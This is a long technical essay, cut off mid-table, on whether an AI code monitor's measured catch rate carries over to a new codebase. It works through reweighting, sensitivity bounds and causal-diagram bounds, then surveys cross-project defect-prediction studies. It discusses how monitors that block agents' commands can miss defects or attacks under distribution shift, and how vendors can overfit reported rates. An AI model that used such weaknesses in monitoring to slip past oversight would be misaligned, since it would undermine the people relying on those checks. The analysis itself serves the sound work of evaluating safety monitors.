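Suppose half of the source's 2,000 large changes touched a single file and had 20 defects, of which the monitor caught 18. The other half touched several files and had 60 defects, of which it caught 30. If 6,000 of the target's 7,000 large changes touch several files, the target has 395 expected defects and about 211 expected catches, a catch rate of 53% instead of 61%. The first of the original assumptions fails if the team records only size, but both hold once it also records the number of files.

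With finer groups, the team relies on fewer defects in each, here 20 in one group and 60 in another. Overlap also gets harder to satisfy as the team adds features. A classifier that reads the full text of each change could probably tell two companies' code apart by the names of their internal packages. No target item would then have a counterpart in the source, and the weights would be useless. The team needs features detailed enough to explain where defects occur but general enough to appear in both codebases.

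Some target code may have no counterpart in the source, even with coarse features. Suppose the target includes changes to server configuration files, which the source doesn't have. If these changes contain 10% of the target's defects, the estimate becomes a range of about 55% to 65%, because the monitor might catch anywhere from none to all of those defects.

Unlabelled code shows what share of the changes are of this new type, but not what share of the defects they contain. If there are 1,000 configuration changes and 33 contain defects, they would account for 10% of all defects. If 100 contain defects, the share would be 25%, and the range of possible overall catch rates would widen to between 46% and 71%. A fitted defect model will still produce an estimate for configuration changes by extrapolating from application code, so the team has to check whether the labelled code includes any.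 The team can also report a catch rate for application code only, much as the lung cancer analysis restricted its target to people who could have joined the trial.

### What unlabelled code cannot settle

Overlap can be examined by comparing features, but testing exchangeability requires labels from the target. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) points out that even perfect knowledge of the labelled source and the unlabelled target doesn't determine a classifier's accuracy on the target without restrictions on how the two may differ.

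For example, 25% of changes in a target might be large, up from 20% in the same source. The target's developers may simply write more large changes. Exchangeability then holds, about 1.4% of changes are defective, and the monitor catches 66.8% of the defects. Alternatively, the target may have more defects, with defective changes large as often as they are in the source. The base rate would then be 11.8%, and the catch rate would stay at 68.3%. Both explanations fit the target's code exactly. The catch rates are close, but out of 10,000 changes the monitor misses 46 defects under the first explanation and 373 under the second.

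Unlabelled code can rule out some explanations. Extra defects alone can't explain the earlier target, where 70% of changes are large, because only 67% of the source's defective changes are large. Where the code fits both explanations, the team has to choose between carrying over predictive values and carrying over sensitivity and specificity, a choice Sadatsafavi and colleagues describe. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the base rate and the features to change together, but only if few features change.

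A feature may also mean different things in the two datasets. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimated the F1 score, which combines catch rate and precision, of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. When the mix of customers included more inactive ones, reweighting was off by 0.01 on average. When a simulated database fault recorded half of the customers as inactive, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed. The data showed less activity in both cases. Similarly, a company that combines a week of small commits into one change will appear to write large changes, and reweighting by size will treat each one as a single large piece of work.

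The source's labels can mislead too, because people don't choose at random which items to examine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes models trained to detect heart disease from the electrocardiograms of patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Models for heart attacks still worked on untested patients, with AUROCs of about 0.7. A model for unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.31, so patients it scored higher tended to have fewer cardiac events over the next month. The likely reason is that doctors had tested some patients whose electrocardiograms showed little sign of disease, so the model learned misleading associations. Likewise, if reviewers closely examine small, tidy changes only after an incident, m(x) will be too high for such changes in general.

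### Letting the chance of a defect shift

Since nobody can test exchangeability without labels, a team can ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with an exponential tilt. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the tilt multiplies the odds for every x by the same factor:

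target odds of a defect given x = e^γ × source odds of a defect given x.

Setting γ to zero restores exchangeability. You can't estimate γ from unlabelled data, but you can narrow it down if you roughly know the target's base rate, because each value of γ implies a different total number of defects. In the paper's example, the model predicts death within ten years of heart surgery, and 18.6% of the patients in the source study died. Letting the target's death rate range from half to twice that figure meant multiplying the odds by between 0.39 and 3.5. The model's Brier risk, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

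The 2024 paper applies the same tilt to sensitivity, but it has almost no effect when defects are rare. In the two-size example, doubling the odds of a defect for every change raises the target's base rate from about 3% to 5.7%, while the catch rate stays at 61.3%. The tilt roughly doubles both the expected catches and the expected defects, so their ratio barely changes.

The catch rate estimate doesn't require full exchangeability. It holds even if, say, the target's developers are twice as error-prone on every type of change. But a team that sees a stable 61% in this analysis could feel safer than it should, because the catch rate is vulnerable to shifts that affect some changes more than others, above all to a difference between flagged and unflagged changes. Suppose the flagged changes are as likely to be defective as the source data suggest, but the unflagged ones are twice as likely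 to be defective as those data suggest. The expected misses rise from 114 to about 228, and the catch rate falls to 44%. If the unflagged changes are instead half as likely to be defective, the catch rate rises to 76%. Reviewing the alerts would confirm the expected 181 catches in either case, so it wouldn't reveal the shift.

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, allow for uneven shifts of this kind. They group patients by the predictions of the models under study and let the odds in each group move up or down by a different amount, within a set limit. To find which of two models is better before the outcomes are known, they bound the difference between the models' errors directly. Bounding each error separately and subtracting would leave a range even for two identical models, whose errors always differ by zero.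 In their simulations, subtraction gave ranges about two and a half times as wide as the direct method did.

They also tested the method on breast cancer and childhood kidney cancer data, hiding the target outcomes until the end. It often picked no winner, but when it did, the outcomes never contradicted its choice. A buyer could use the same idea to compare two monitors, since only defects that one flags and the other misses can make their catch rates differ. The bounds are for Brier risk, so the buyer would have to rework them.

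### Bounds from a causal diagram

The tilt limits how much the chance of a defect may change, whatever the cause. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) instead uses a selection diagram, which marks the mechanisms that may differ between source and target. When the diagram doesn't allow an exact transport formula, the method searches all causal models that agree with the diagram and the source data, and reports the highest error a classifier could have in the target. Unmarked mechanisms must work as they do in the source, while those that may differ from every source can take whatever form raises the error most. For variables with a limited number of values, the paper proves that this bound is tight, so no smaller value would be safe. For larger problems, the method represents the mechanisms with neural networks, and the guarantee then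 holds only with very large samples.

One experiment used simulated data in which every mechanism was known. One classifier had error rates of 1% and 4% in the two sources but a worst-case error rate of 90%, because it relied on a variable whose mechanism could change. Another had error rates of 3% and 5% in the sources and a worst case of only about 5%. It used an effect of the label that arose in the same way everywhere.

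The other main experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The task was to tell whether a digit was five or higher. In the sources, the colour agreed with the answer 90% or 80% of the time, but in the target it could relate to the answer in any way. A classifier trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error of about 95%. Two training methods designed for such changes had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Jalaldoust and colleagues then trained a classifier repeatedly against the worst targets their search could find. Its worst-case error fell to about 25%, the same as for a classifier given the digits without colour. They note that the comparison isn't quite fair, because only their method was given the information that colour was the unreliable part.

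A monitor's equivalent of colour might be coding style or the wording of commit messages. A team could get a useful bound if it could name such a feature and was willing to assume that everything else works the same way in both codebases. It would need to bound the catch rate rather than the overall error, because when defects are rare, a monitor can miss all of them and still have a low overall error. In the two-size example, a monitor that never flags anything is wrong on only 1.2% of source changes.

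If the square points at the code, defects may look entirely different in the target, and the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Jalaldoust and colleagues concede that needing a diagram restricts them to a narrow class of problems, and that text and images are hard to describe in causal terms. That difficulty extends to source code, which is a kind of text. A follow-up, *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), finds that such bounds help most when the target has only a few labelled examples and add little once it has many.

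### Which features of code might work

Any features used for this purpose should explain most of the variation in both the chance of a defect and the monitor's catch rate. The number of files needed to understand a flaw, which mattered in Yang and colleagues' study, is undefined for a change that has no flaw. The number of files a change touches is easier to count and may be an adequate substitute. The programming language, the part of the system affected, and whether a person or an agent wrote the change are also easy to record.

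*Bellwethers* (2017) describes a review of 28 studies that found conflicting results on whether most traditional metrics of object-oriented code indicate defects. The one metric that often proved useful was "response for class", which counts the methods that may run when an object receives a message. If the link between a metric and defects varies this much between studies, a team can't assume that the same metric value means the same chance of a defect in its own code as in another codebase. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how projects work and keep records. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017) summarizes Turhan's 2012 list of ways in which software datasets differ. The list includes "domain shift", where data become inconsistent because people do the same thing in different ways.

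Another option is to use the monitor's own suspicion score. If the scores are well calibrated in the target codebase, the catch rate is the sum of the scores of flagged items divided by the sum of all scores. Overlap is easy to satisfy because both codebases will have items at most scores. The estimate is most vulnerable to miscalibration at very low scores, where most items fall. If items scored at 0.2% are defective 0.4% of the time, there are twice as many misses among them as their scores imply. Detecting such a small difference would take thousands of labelled items.

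*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model to predict a classifier's accuracy, instead of choosing an assumption in advance. The second model is trained on many labelled datasets, using measurements of how far each one differs from the classifier's training data. For monitors, this would require labelled defects from many codebases, and the new codebase would have to differ from them in ways covered by the second model's training.

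Most tests of these methods used data on patients, coloured digits or streaming customers. Medical records have a few dozen columns, such as age and years of smoking, that doctors already have reason to link to disease and that hospitals record in broadly similar ways. Software has no agreed list of such features, so a team applying the formula to code has to justify the features it chose as well as its calculations.

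## Defect predictors moved between projects: the record

Since at least 2002, software engineers have tested defect detectors built on one project on code from another. They usually had defect labels for both projects, so they could check how well each detector worked on the second. The detectors were much simpler than today's AI monitors.

A defect predictor is a small statistical model that estimates which parts of a program are likely to contain defects. Its inputs are a few measurements of each file or component, not the code itself. The main ones are churn (how much code developers have recently added, deleted or modified), complexity (often the number of separate paths through the code) and the number of bugs found before release. Researchers fit the model to past releases, usually labeling each file by whether anyone reported a defect in it after release. Testers then concentrate on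 the files with the highest predicted risk.

This works fairly well within one project. *Cross-project defect prediction* (Zimmermann) lists six models from earlier work at Microsoft, and the one based on churn had a precision of 79% and a catch rate of 80%. But a new project has no past releases to learn from, and an older one may have poor records. Cross-project defect prediction addresses this by training the model on a different project's history. Another motive, given in *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction* (Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna, 2017), is that a company's own records may no longer reflect how it works.

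### Twelve systems and 622 pairs

Zimmermann and four colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2009. It won a Test of Time Award ten years later, and Zimmermann and Nagappan marked the award with a keynote, *Cross-project Defect Prediction* (2019). The team collected 28 datasets from 12 systems: Firefox, Eclipse, two Apache projects and eight Microsoft products, including Internet Explorer, the Windows kernel and SQL Server. For some systems, the data covered several versions, or both files and larger components.

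The models had six inputs. Five were lines added, lines deleted, lines modified, complexity and pre-release bugs, each divided by total lines of code. The sixth was roughly the number of changed lines per commit. For each of the 756 pairs of datasets, counting each direction separately, the team fitted a logistic regression to one dataset and tested it on the other. According to *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction*, 622 pairs remained after the team excluded pairs from the same product and models that made the same prediction for every item.

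A pair counted as a success if precision, catch rate and accuracy (the share of all items classified correctly) were all above 75%. Only 21 pairs, or 3.4%, passed. Average precision was 37%.

This was a demanding test. Four of the six Microsoft models on Zimmermann's list would have failed it on precision or catch rate, even though they were predicting defects in the company's own software. So the 3.4% doesn't mean that 96.6% of the models got much worse when they moved. A later study by He and colleagues, which the mapping study summarizes, required a catch rate above 70% and a precision above 50%. They tried every combination of one, two or three source projects for 34 targets, and 2.5% of the combinations passed. Models trained on the target's own data also did poorly, with the best type catching only 49% of defects on average. For 18 of the 34 targets, at least one combination passed,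 but finding it by trial required the target's labels.

### Firefox and Internet Explorer

A model trained on Firefox worked well on Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76% and a catch rate of 88%. A model trained on Internet Explorer and tested on Firefox had a precision of 54% and a catch rate of 4%.

We can also work out from these figures how much each model flagged. For every 100 defective items in Internet Explorer, the Firefox model flagged about 116 items, 88 of them correctly. For every 100 defective items in Firefox, the Internet Explorer model flagged about seven, four of them correctly. The Internet Explorer model may have ranked Firefox's files badly, or it may have ranked them well but given almost all of them scores below the threshold. We can't determine which from precision and catch rate at one threshold.

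The team then tested whether predictors work better when they come from similar projects. They ran 375 significance tests, with a correction for running so many, on features such as the company, the type of product, the programming language and whether the developers reviewed each other's code. Predictors moved between projects in the same domain had higher accuracy but no significant difference in catch rate. Those moved between projects in the same programming language had higher accuracy but a lower catch rate.

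Accuracy counts every item, so where most items are sound, a model can gain accuracy by flagging fewer items. In every comparison where catch rate and accuracy both changed significantly, they changed in opposite directions. Similarity between projects may therefore have affected how many items the models flagged more than how well they separated defective items from sound ones.

Catch rates were also lower when both projects used Java and higher when both used C or C++. The Java systems were Eclipse and the two Apache projects, while most of the C and C++ systems came from Microsoft, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of who wrote the code.

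Firefox and Internet Explorer are both browsers written in C and C++ by teams that reviewed code. These similarities can't explain why prediction worked better in one direction than the other, because they are the same whichever project is the source. One possible explanation is the difference in pre-release bugs per line, since precision and catch rate were both higher when the target had more of them than the source. A model trained on a project with few bugs learns a low threshold for what counts as many, so it will flag a lot of code in a buggier project. A model trained on the buggier project may flag almost nothing in the cleaner one.

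### Models that judge single changes

*Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*, by Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues, tests the defect predictors most similar to a monitor that reviews commits. They judged individual changes in 11 open-source projects, which had about 3,000 to 98,000 changes each. The share of defective changes ranged from 5% in Mozilla to 44% in Rhino, a JavaScript engine.

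The inputs were the number of subsystems and files a change touched, how evenly the change was spread over those files, the size of the files, the size of the change relative to them, and whether it fixed an earlier bug. The team left out the developer's experience because a new project has no record of it. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees into a probability. They flagged a change when that probability passed 0.5.

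Each of the 11 models was tested on held-out changes from the project it was trained on and on the other ten projects, which makes 110 cross-project pairs. Catch rates were between 63% and 74% on the models' own projects, but ranged from 10% to 91% on the others. The model trained on Bugzilla, a bug tracker, caught 63% of defective changes in Bugzilla, 67% in Mozilla and 10% in the image editor GIMP.

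The home catch rate, used as an estimate for the other ten projects, would have been off by 14 percentage points on average. In 23 of the 110 pairs, the true catch rate was more than 20 points below the estimate.

The 91% catch rate is less impressive than it looks because the model must have flagged about three-quarters of all changes to reach it. The model was trained on Eclipse's Java tools and tested on Columba, an email program, where 31% of changes were defective and its precision was 38%. A catch rate can hold up or even rise on a new codebase simply because the detector flags nearly everything there, so it is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate on that codebase.

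Models that did better on the project they were trained on did not tend to do better on other projects. Kamei and colleagues ranked 11 models by their AUROC on their own project and compared this with their median AUROC on the other projects. The rank correlation was 0.036, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate relation, but a buyer who picked the model with the best score on its own project would have gained little from doing so.

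### A threshold fitted to its source

Before training, the team balanced each dataset by deleting sound changes at random until half of the remainder were defective. They then repeated the experiment without this step. The AUROCs barely changed, but the catch rates fell sharply. For four of the training projects, the results on the other ten were:

| Trained on | Defective share in training project | AUROC, unbalanced | Catch rate, unbalanced | Catch rate, balanced |
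|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 5% | 0.65–0.77 | 0–3% | 25–57% |
| Eclipse Platform | 15% | 0.66–0.80 | 3–30% | 52–86% |
| Bugzilla | 37% | 0.42–0.72 | 7–57% | 10–67% |
| Rhino | 44% | 0.63–0.76 | 38–69% | 54–78% |

Without balancing, the Mozilla and Rhino models ranked other projects' changes about equally well, but the Mozilla model caught almost none of the defects and the Rhino model caught around half. Defects are rare in Mozilla, so a model trained there seldom gives any change a probability above 0.5. It caught only 6% of defects even on Mozilla itself. Every model used the same 0.5 threshold, but the share of defects it caught at that threshold depended on the base rate in the training project.

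Bugzilla's model had a different problem. Its AUROC on Maven, a build tool, was only 0.42, so it tended to score sound changes higher than defective ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that. One possible cause is the input that records whether a change is a bug fix. The team set it by searching commit messages for a bug number or words such as "bug" and "fix". By this test, 86% of Bugzilla's changes were fixes, compared with 15% of Maven's. Bugzilla's developers probably cited a bug number for almost any kind of work, so the same input meant different things in the two projects.

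Commit messages also affected the labels. Kamei and colleagues used the SZZ algorithm, which finds bug fixes and traces the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. If nobody recorded the bug, or the fix's commit message lacked the right keywords, the algorithm labeled the faulty change as sound. Some of the variation in catch rates may therefore come from differences in how projects kept their records.

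### Thirty studies together

Hosseini and colleagues reviewed the research up to 2015 and found 30 studies that met their quality standard. Where a study had also trained models on the target project's own data, they used a meta-analysis to compare those models with the ones trained on other projects. The figures below give the differences in standard deviations, not percentage points. A positive number means the models from other projects did better.

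| Measure | Studies | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 11 | +0.27 | −0.35 to 0.88 |
| Precision | 7 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 |
| AUROC | 4 | −0.58 | −1.20 to 0.03 |

Precision was lower for models from other projects in six of the seven studies, and the results varied no more between studies than chance would explain. The catch rate was slightly higher on average for models from other projects, but the difference varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one move. The estimated standard deviation of the true effect between studies is about 0.95, more than three times the average effect. A team moving a model to a new project could reasonably have expected its catch rate to either rise or fall.

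The average also makes models moved between projects look better than they should against models trained on the target project. Many of the studies proposed a new way to adapt the moved model to its target, which tended to raise the catch rate, while the models trained on the target were usually the simplest available. Hosseini and colleagues found that moved models without such adaptation tended to have low catch rates and fairly high precision. There were exceptions, such as Turhan and colleagues' unadapted models for NASA software, which caught more defects than models trained on the target project but more than doubled the false alarm rate.

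Hosseini and colleagues concluded that cross-project prediction needed more research before anyone could trust it in practice. In the same year, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, replicated 24 published methods and found that the methods seldom reached 75% on precision, catch rate and accuracy at the same time.

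### The objection from inspection budgets

Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu argued in 2012 that such scores understate how useful these models are. A team with a week for extra testing starts with the most suspicious files and stops when the week is over, rather than inspecting every file that scores above 0.5. The number of defects it finds per line it reads is then the measure that matters.

The mapping study describes a test on 38 versions of nine projects, which compared models trained on other projects with models trained on earlier versions of the same project. The models from other projects did worse on AUROC and the F1 score. The researchers also plotted the share of defects found against the share of lines inspected, taking files in order of predicted risk, and used the area under this curve as a score. On that score, the two kinds of model did not differ significantly.

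Kamei and colleagues' results partly support this objection. The unbalanced Mozilla model would look useless if judged only by its catch rate of 0–3%, but lowering a model's threshold can raise its catch rate. If a model has an AUROC of 0.75 and its scores for defective and sound changes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to flag 20% of sound changes would catch about 54% of defective ones. Hosseini and colleagues also mention an industrial project that used data from very different kinds of software and reported 72% less inspection work.

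*Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) tested whether the argument held for the rest of the field. It scored 26 methods on cost measures, including the share of defects found by inspecting 20% of the code. Rankings by cost did not correlate with the usual rankings, so Rahman and colleagues were right that ordinary scores can mislead. *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (Herbold, 2019) likewise concluded that fixed thresholds on such scores are a poor way to define success. But the 2018 study also found that treating all code as defective had a lower average cost than using the predictors. Only one method ever beat that baseline significantly, on one cost measure and one of the two datasets.

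That comparison depends heavily on the base rate. One of Herbold's measures charges 1 for each false alarm and 15 for each missed defect. With base rate b, catch rate c and false alarm rate f, a predictor is cheaper than reviewing everything only if

15b(1 − c) < (1 − b)(1 − f).

In the larger of Herbold's datasets, 34% of items were defective. A predictor with a false alarm rate of 30% would need a catch rate above 91% to be worth using. If only 1% of items were defective, the same predictor would be better than reviewing everything even if it caught nothing, because so much of that review would be wasted. Herbold's result is therefore weak evidence against monitors that look for rare defects.

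The better reply to Rahman and colleagues is that a predictor's usefulness is a separate question from its catch rate. A predictor can save a team time even if no one knows what share of defects it finds. Their objection applies if an AI monitor ranks changes for a reviewer with an hour to spare, because only the order matters. If the monitor itself allows or blocks an agent's commands, the threshold determines every outcome. A safety argument that relies on the monitor catching 80% of harmful commands needs the rate at that threshold to hold on the new codebase. Even with a fixed review budget, someone still has to measure the share of defects in the top 20% of the target's code or justify carrying that figure over from another project.

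### How far the comparison with AI monitors goes

The record of these predictors is probably too pessimistic a guide to how well AI monitors transfer between codebases. A model with six inputs can't detect a missing permission check. It can only learn that files with a lot of churn tend to have more defects, and that link depends on how a particular team works. A language model reads the code around the missing check and can explain what is wrong, and a missing check is a defect for much the same reason in many codebases.

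Most of these predictors also learned from a single project, whereas a general language model has learned from a vast range of code. Kamei and colleagues' results suggest that training on more projects helps, since a model trained on the other ten projects together reached 85% to 96% of the AUROC of a model trained on the target project itself. But AUROC measures ranking, so this result doesn't show that the catch rate at a fixed threshold became equally stable.

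Developers still fit parts of an AI monitor to particular code when they choose its prompt and threshold by looking at results on their own test items. If those items come from one company's codebase, the monitor can rank defects well on another codebase but have the wrong threshold for it. For example, the detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested on banking tasks ranked attacks well but missed most of them at its old threshold, much like the Mozilla model on a smaller scale.

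The published catch rate can also be fitted to the test items. Suppose a vendor tries twenty prompts on the same 200 known defects and reports the best result. If every prompt has a true catch rate of 70%, the best would score about 76% by luck, assuming their errors were independent. Different prompts for one model tend to miss the same defects, so the exaggeration would be smaller in practice, but it would still disappear on new code.

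Teams can detect one of these failures without labels by tracking the share of items flagged. The Internet Explorer model flagged almost nothing in Firefox, and the Eclipse model flagged about three-quarters of Columba's changes. A large change in the share flagged after a move is a good reason to stop relying on the old catch rate, though it doesn't reveal the new one, because the base rate may have changed too. An unchanged share is weaker evidence that the old catch rate still holds, since a monitor can flag as many items as before and pick the wrong ones.

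## Remedies for failed transfer and how they held up

By 2015, software engineers had proposed more than twenty ways to make a defect predictor work on a project it was not trained on. Most of them adjust the training data or its measurements to make the training project more similar to the new one. These methods need no defect labels from the new project, only measurements that a tool can collect automatically. Inventors often tested their methods on about ten projects, and other researchers later compared the methods on many more.

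### Training on the most similar code

In 2007 a Turkish maker of household appliances wanted a defect predictor but had no defect records. Researchers trained one on NASA's records, and the company found real bugs in the code that the predictor flagged. Turhan, Menzies and colleagues then tested this approach on seven NASA projects and three from the Turkish company in *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*. They used a naive Bayes classifier to assess individual functions. It treats each measurement as a separate piece of evidence and combines them into a probability.

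A predictor trained on the other six NASA projects had a median catch rate of 97%, compared with 75% for one trained on the target project's own functions. But its false alarm rate was also higher, at 64% compared with 29%. The researchers showed these figures to five groups of users, and none would accept so many false alarms.

Their remedy was a nearest-neighbour filter. For every function awaiting a verdict in the target, it finds the ten functions in the other projects with the closest measurements, such as length and number of branches. It pools these neighbours, removes duplicates and trains the predictor on what is left. These are the median results for each NASA project:

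| Project | Catch rate, all foreign data | Catch rate, filtered | Catch rate, own data | False alarms, all foreign data | False alarms, filtered | False alarms, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM1 | 98% | 82% | 80% | 91% | 44% | 33% |
| MW1 | 90% | 68% | 50% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| PC1 | 99% | 77% | 62% | 94% | 48% | 28% |
| KC1 | 94% | 65% | 82% | 60% | 24% | 35% |
| KC2 | 94% | 79% | 82% | 67% | 25% | 26% |
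| KC3 | 81% | 65% | 80% | 27% | 18% | 21% |
| MC2 | 83% | 56% | 67% | 71% | 31% | 36% |

Averaged over the seven projects, the filter cut the false-alarm rate from 68% to 32%, but it also cut the catch rate from 91% to 70%. Raising the unfiltered predictor's threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to 32% would have left a catch rate of about 66%, assuming the scores of defective and sound functions follow bell curves of equal width. By this rough calculation, the filter improved the ranking of functions only slightly.

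The filter also worked on the Turkish projects, where predictors trained on filtered NASA data caught 70%, 88% and 100% of defects, with false alarm rates between 25% and 38%. Those projects are small, though, and the one with the 100% catch rate had only eight defective functions.

The filter assumes that functions with similar measurements are equally likely to be defective in any company. It also finds ten neighbours for every function, however distant, so it gives no warning when the source has nothing comparable. A team with an AI monitor could similarly calculate the catch rate on only the labelled source items that most resemble its own code. This is a cruder version of reweighting and relies on the same assumptions.

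Turhan and colleagues recommended the filter only as a stopgap. For five of the seven NASA projects, a predictor trained on 100 of the project's own functions did as well as one trained on more, and the other two needed 200 and 300. They think the simple code measurements it uses contain little information, so a predictor soon learns all it can from them. Measuring a catch rate takes more data, because a hundred functions from CM1 would include about ten defective ones, and a catch rate of 80% measured on ten defects has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

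### Aligning typical values

Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed a simpler remedy in 2009. It puts each measurement on a logarithmic scale and shifts every project so that its median matches that of a reference project:

aligned value = log(1 + value) − project's median log + reference project's median log.

Suppose the median file has 199 changed lines in the source and 49 in the target, and the predictor has learned to flag files with more than 799. Shifting logarithms is the same as multiplying or dividing, here by (1 + 199)/(1 + 49) = 4, so alignment treats a target file with 199 changed lines like a source file with 799. The predictor then flags a target file with 299 changed lines, which it would not flag without alignment, but it still passes one with 149.

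This method assumes that a file's position relative to its project's median indicates the same risk in every project. That makes sense if the projects differ only in habits, such as how much work developers put into one commit. But the target's files may have fewer changed lines because the product is mature and has few bugs left. Alignment would then lower the cut-off and flag many sound files. The measurements look the same in both cases, so a team has to know why its files differ.

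For an AI monitor, the equivalent is to align the suspicion scores, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for the target.

### Mapping two projects into a common space

Transfer component analysis goes further than matching medians. It combines the original measurements into new variables whose distributions are similar in the source and target, and trains the predictor on those. Nam, Pan and Kim adapted it to defect prediction in 2013 and tried it on eight projects. Their version, TCA+, first chooses among five options for scaling the data, including no scaling.

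TCA+ proved hard to run on large collections because it uses a matrix with a row and a column for every training item. Herbold and colleagues allowed each method 32 gigabytes of memory and a day per result, and TCA+ finished on only the smallest of their five collections, ReLink, which has three projects. Herbold tried again with up to 64 processor cores and 256 gigabytes, but the run on a collection of 17,681 items still exceeded the 48-hour limit. On ReLink, TCA+ had an average F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for median alignment, but three projects are too few to settle which method is better.

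The method assumes that once the distributions match, the new variables relate to defects in the same way in both projects. This assumption can fail when the projects have different defect rates. Suppose 10% of the source's files are defective and 40% of the target's are. If the two distributions match exactly, a predictor that flags the riskiest 10% of the source will also flag about 10% of the target, and so catch at most a quarter of the target's defective files.

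Applying this to an AI monitor would require access to the numbers the model computes internally as it reads code, which customers of a hosted service don't have. The closest a customer could come is to put all code into a standard form first, for instance by running the same formatter on it. This can remove differences in style, but not in how well the defects are hidden.

### Matching measurements with different names

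Two projects sometimes record different measurements. Many NASA datasets have 37 measurements per function, another well-known collection has 61 per class, and the only measurement they share is lines of code. *Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (Nam, Fu and colleagues, 2017) pairs measurements by the shape of their distributions. The method keeps the most informative 15% of the source's measurements and compares each with every measurement in the target. In the main version, each pair's score is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is low when two samples are unlikely to come from the same distribution.

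The method then drops pairs that score at or below a cut-off and chooses the combination with the highest total score. Suppose A and B are source measurements, C and D are target measurements, and the scores are 0.8 for A–C, 0.3 for A–D, 0.4 for B–C and 0.5 for B–D. A cut-off of 0.3 removes A–D. The method then pairs A with C and B with D, because their total of 1.3 is higher than the 0.4 from pairing only B with C. A predictor might learn that Java classes are risky if they can invoke more than 40 methods, and then apply that limit to the number of operands in another project's functions.

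Nam and colleagues tested this on 34 datasets and compared the median AUROCs:

| Predictor | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on the target's own data | 0.732 |
| Measurements matched by distribution | 0.711 |
| No labels at all | 0.702 |
| Only the measurements both projects share | 0.632 |

Matching was much better than using only the shared measurements. But it was barely better than a method that uses no defect labels from any project and favours files whose measurements are mostly above the project's medians.

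The matched predictors used only two measurements on average, and they could make no prediction where nothing matched. Predictors from the collection with 61 measurements covered only 35% of the possible targets.

These methods assume that two measurements with similar distributions are related to defects in similar ways, and especially that higher values mean more risk. When that assumption failed on one release of Velocity, a Java template engine, both methods did worse than guessing. Three-quarters of the release's classes were defective. The matched predictor had an AUROC of 0.391 and the method without labels had 0.428, while a predictor trained on Velocity's own data reached 0.714.

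An AI monitor reads the code itself and has no named measurements to match. But a similar problem can arise when a vendor replaces the underlying model with one that scores on a different scale. If the old threshold flagged the top 2% of changes, the team can set a new threshold that also flags the top 2%. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady, although the new model may flag different changes and catch a different share of the defects.

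### Choosing one exemplary source

Krishna and Menzies looked for a better project to train on instead of changing the data. Their method takes a group of projects with known defects, trains a predictor on each project, tests it on the others and keeps the project whose predictor does best. They called this project the bellwether. A team would use the bellwether's predictor on new projects until its predictions began to fail, and then search again.

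Kamei and colleagues' results support this kind of search. Some of their source projects worked much better than others, and how well a predictor did on its own project didn't indicate which, so each predictor has to be tested on other projects.

The bellwether method assumes that the new project resembles the group. It also chooses the best of several candidates. Part of that candidate's lead may be luck, so a fair test needs projects that weren't used to choose it.

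A monitor's vendor could also look for the test codebase whose catch rate is closest to the rates on other codebases. Suppose a monitor catches 40%, 55%, 60% and 80% of defects on four codebases. Either of the middle two rates best predicts the other three, but is still off by 15 percentage points on average. Choosing the test codebase this way avoids the largest errors but doesn't reduce the differences between codebases.

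### Twenty-four methods on the same data

Most papers compared a new method with only a few others, on data the authors chose. Herbold and colleagues rebuilt 24 methods published between 2008 and 2015 and ran them on 86 software releases from five collections. They ranked the methods on four accuracy measures in each collection and averaged the ranks into a score. A score of 1 means that no other method ever did significantly better.

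Median alignment ranked first with a perfect score of 1, and the nearest-neighbour filter ranked second with 0.977. Soon after the paper appeared online, Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that one method had a better average result than another but a lower rank. In *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) traced this to a programming error. Their code had compared the wrong output of a statistical test, which reduced a scale of 1 to 135 to a scale of 0 to 27 and made many real differences look like ties.

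In the corrected ranking, median alignment still came first, with a score of 0.917, just ahead of predictors trained on the target's own data. The nearest-neighbour filter fell out of the leading group. It did very well on two collections, but on NetGene, a collection of four open-source projects, more than half of the competing methods ranked above it on every measure. Six methods beat the simplest approach, training on all the other projects without changing anything, and 17 did worse.

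The detailed results suggest why alignment worked. The table compares naive Bayes predictors on four of the collections. The G-measure is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of sound items that the predictor does not flag, so it is low if either is low. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold.

| Collection | AUROC, untreated | AUROC, aligned | G-measure, untreated | G-measure, aligned |
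|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jureczko (62 releases) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
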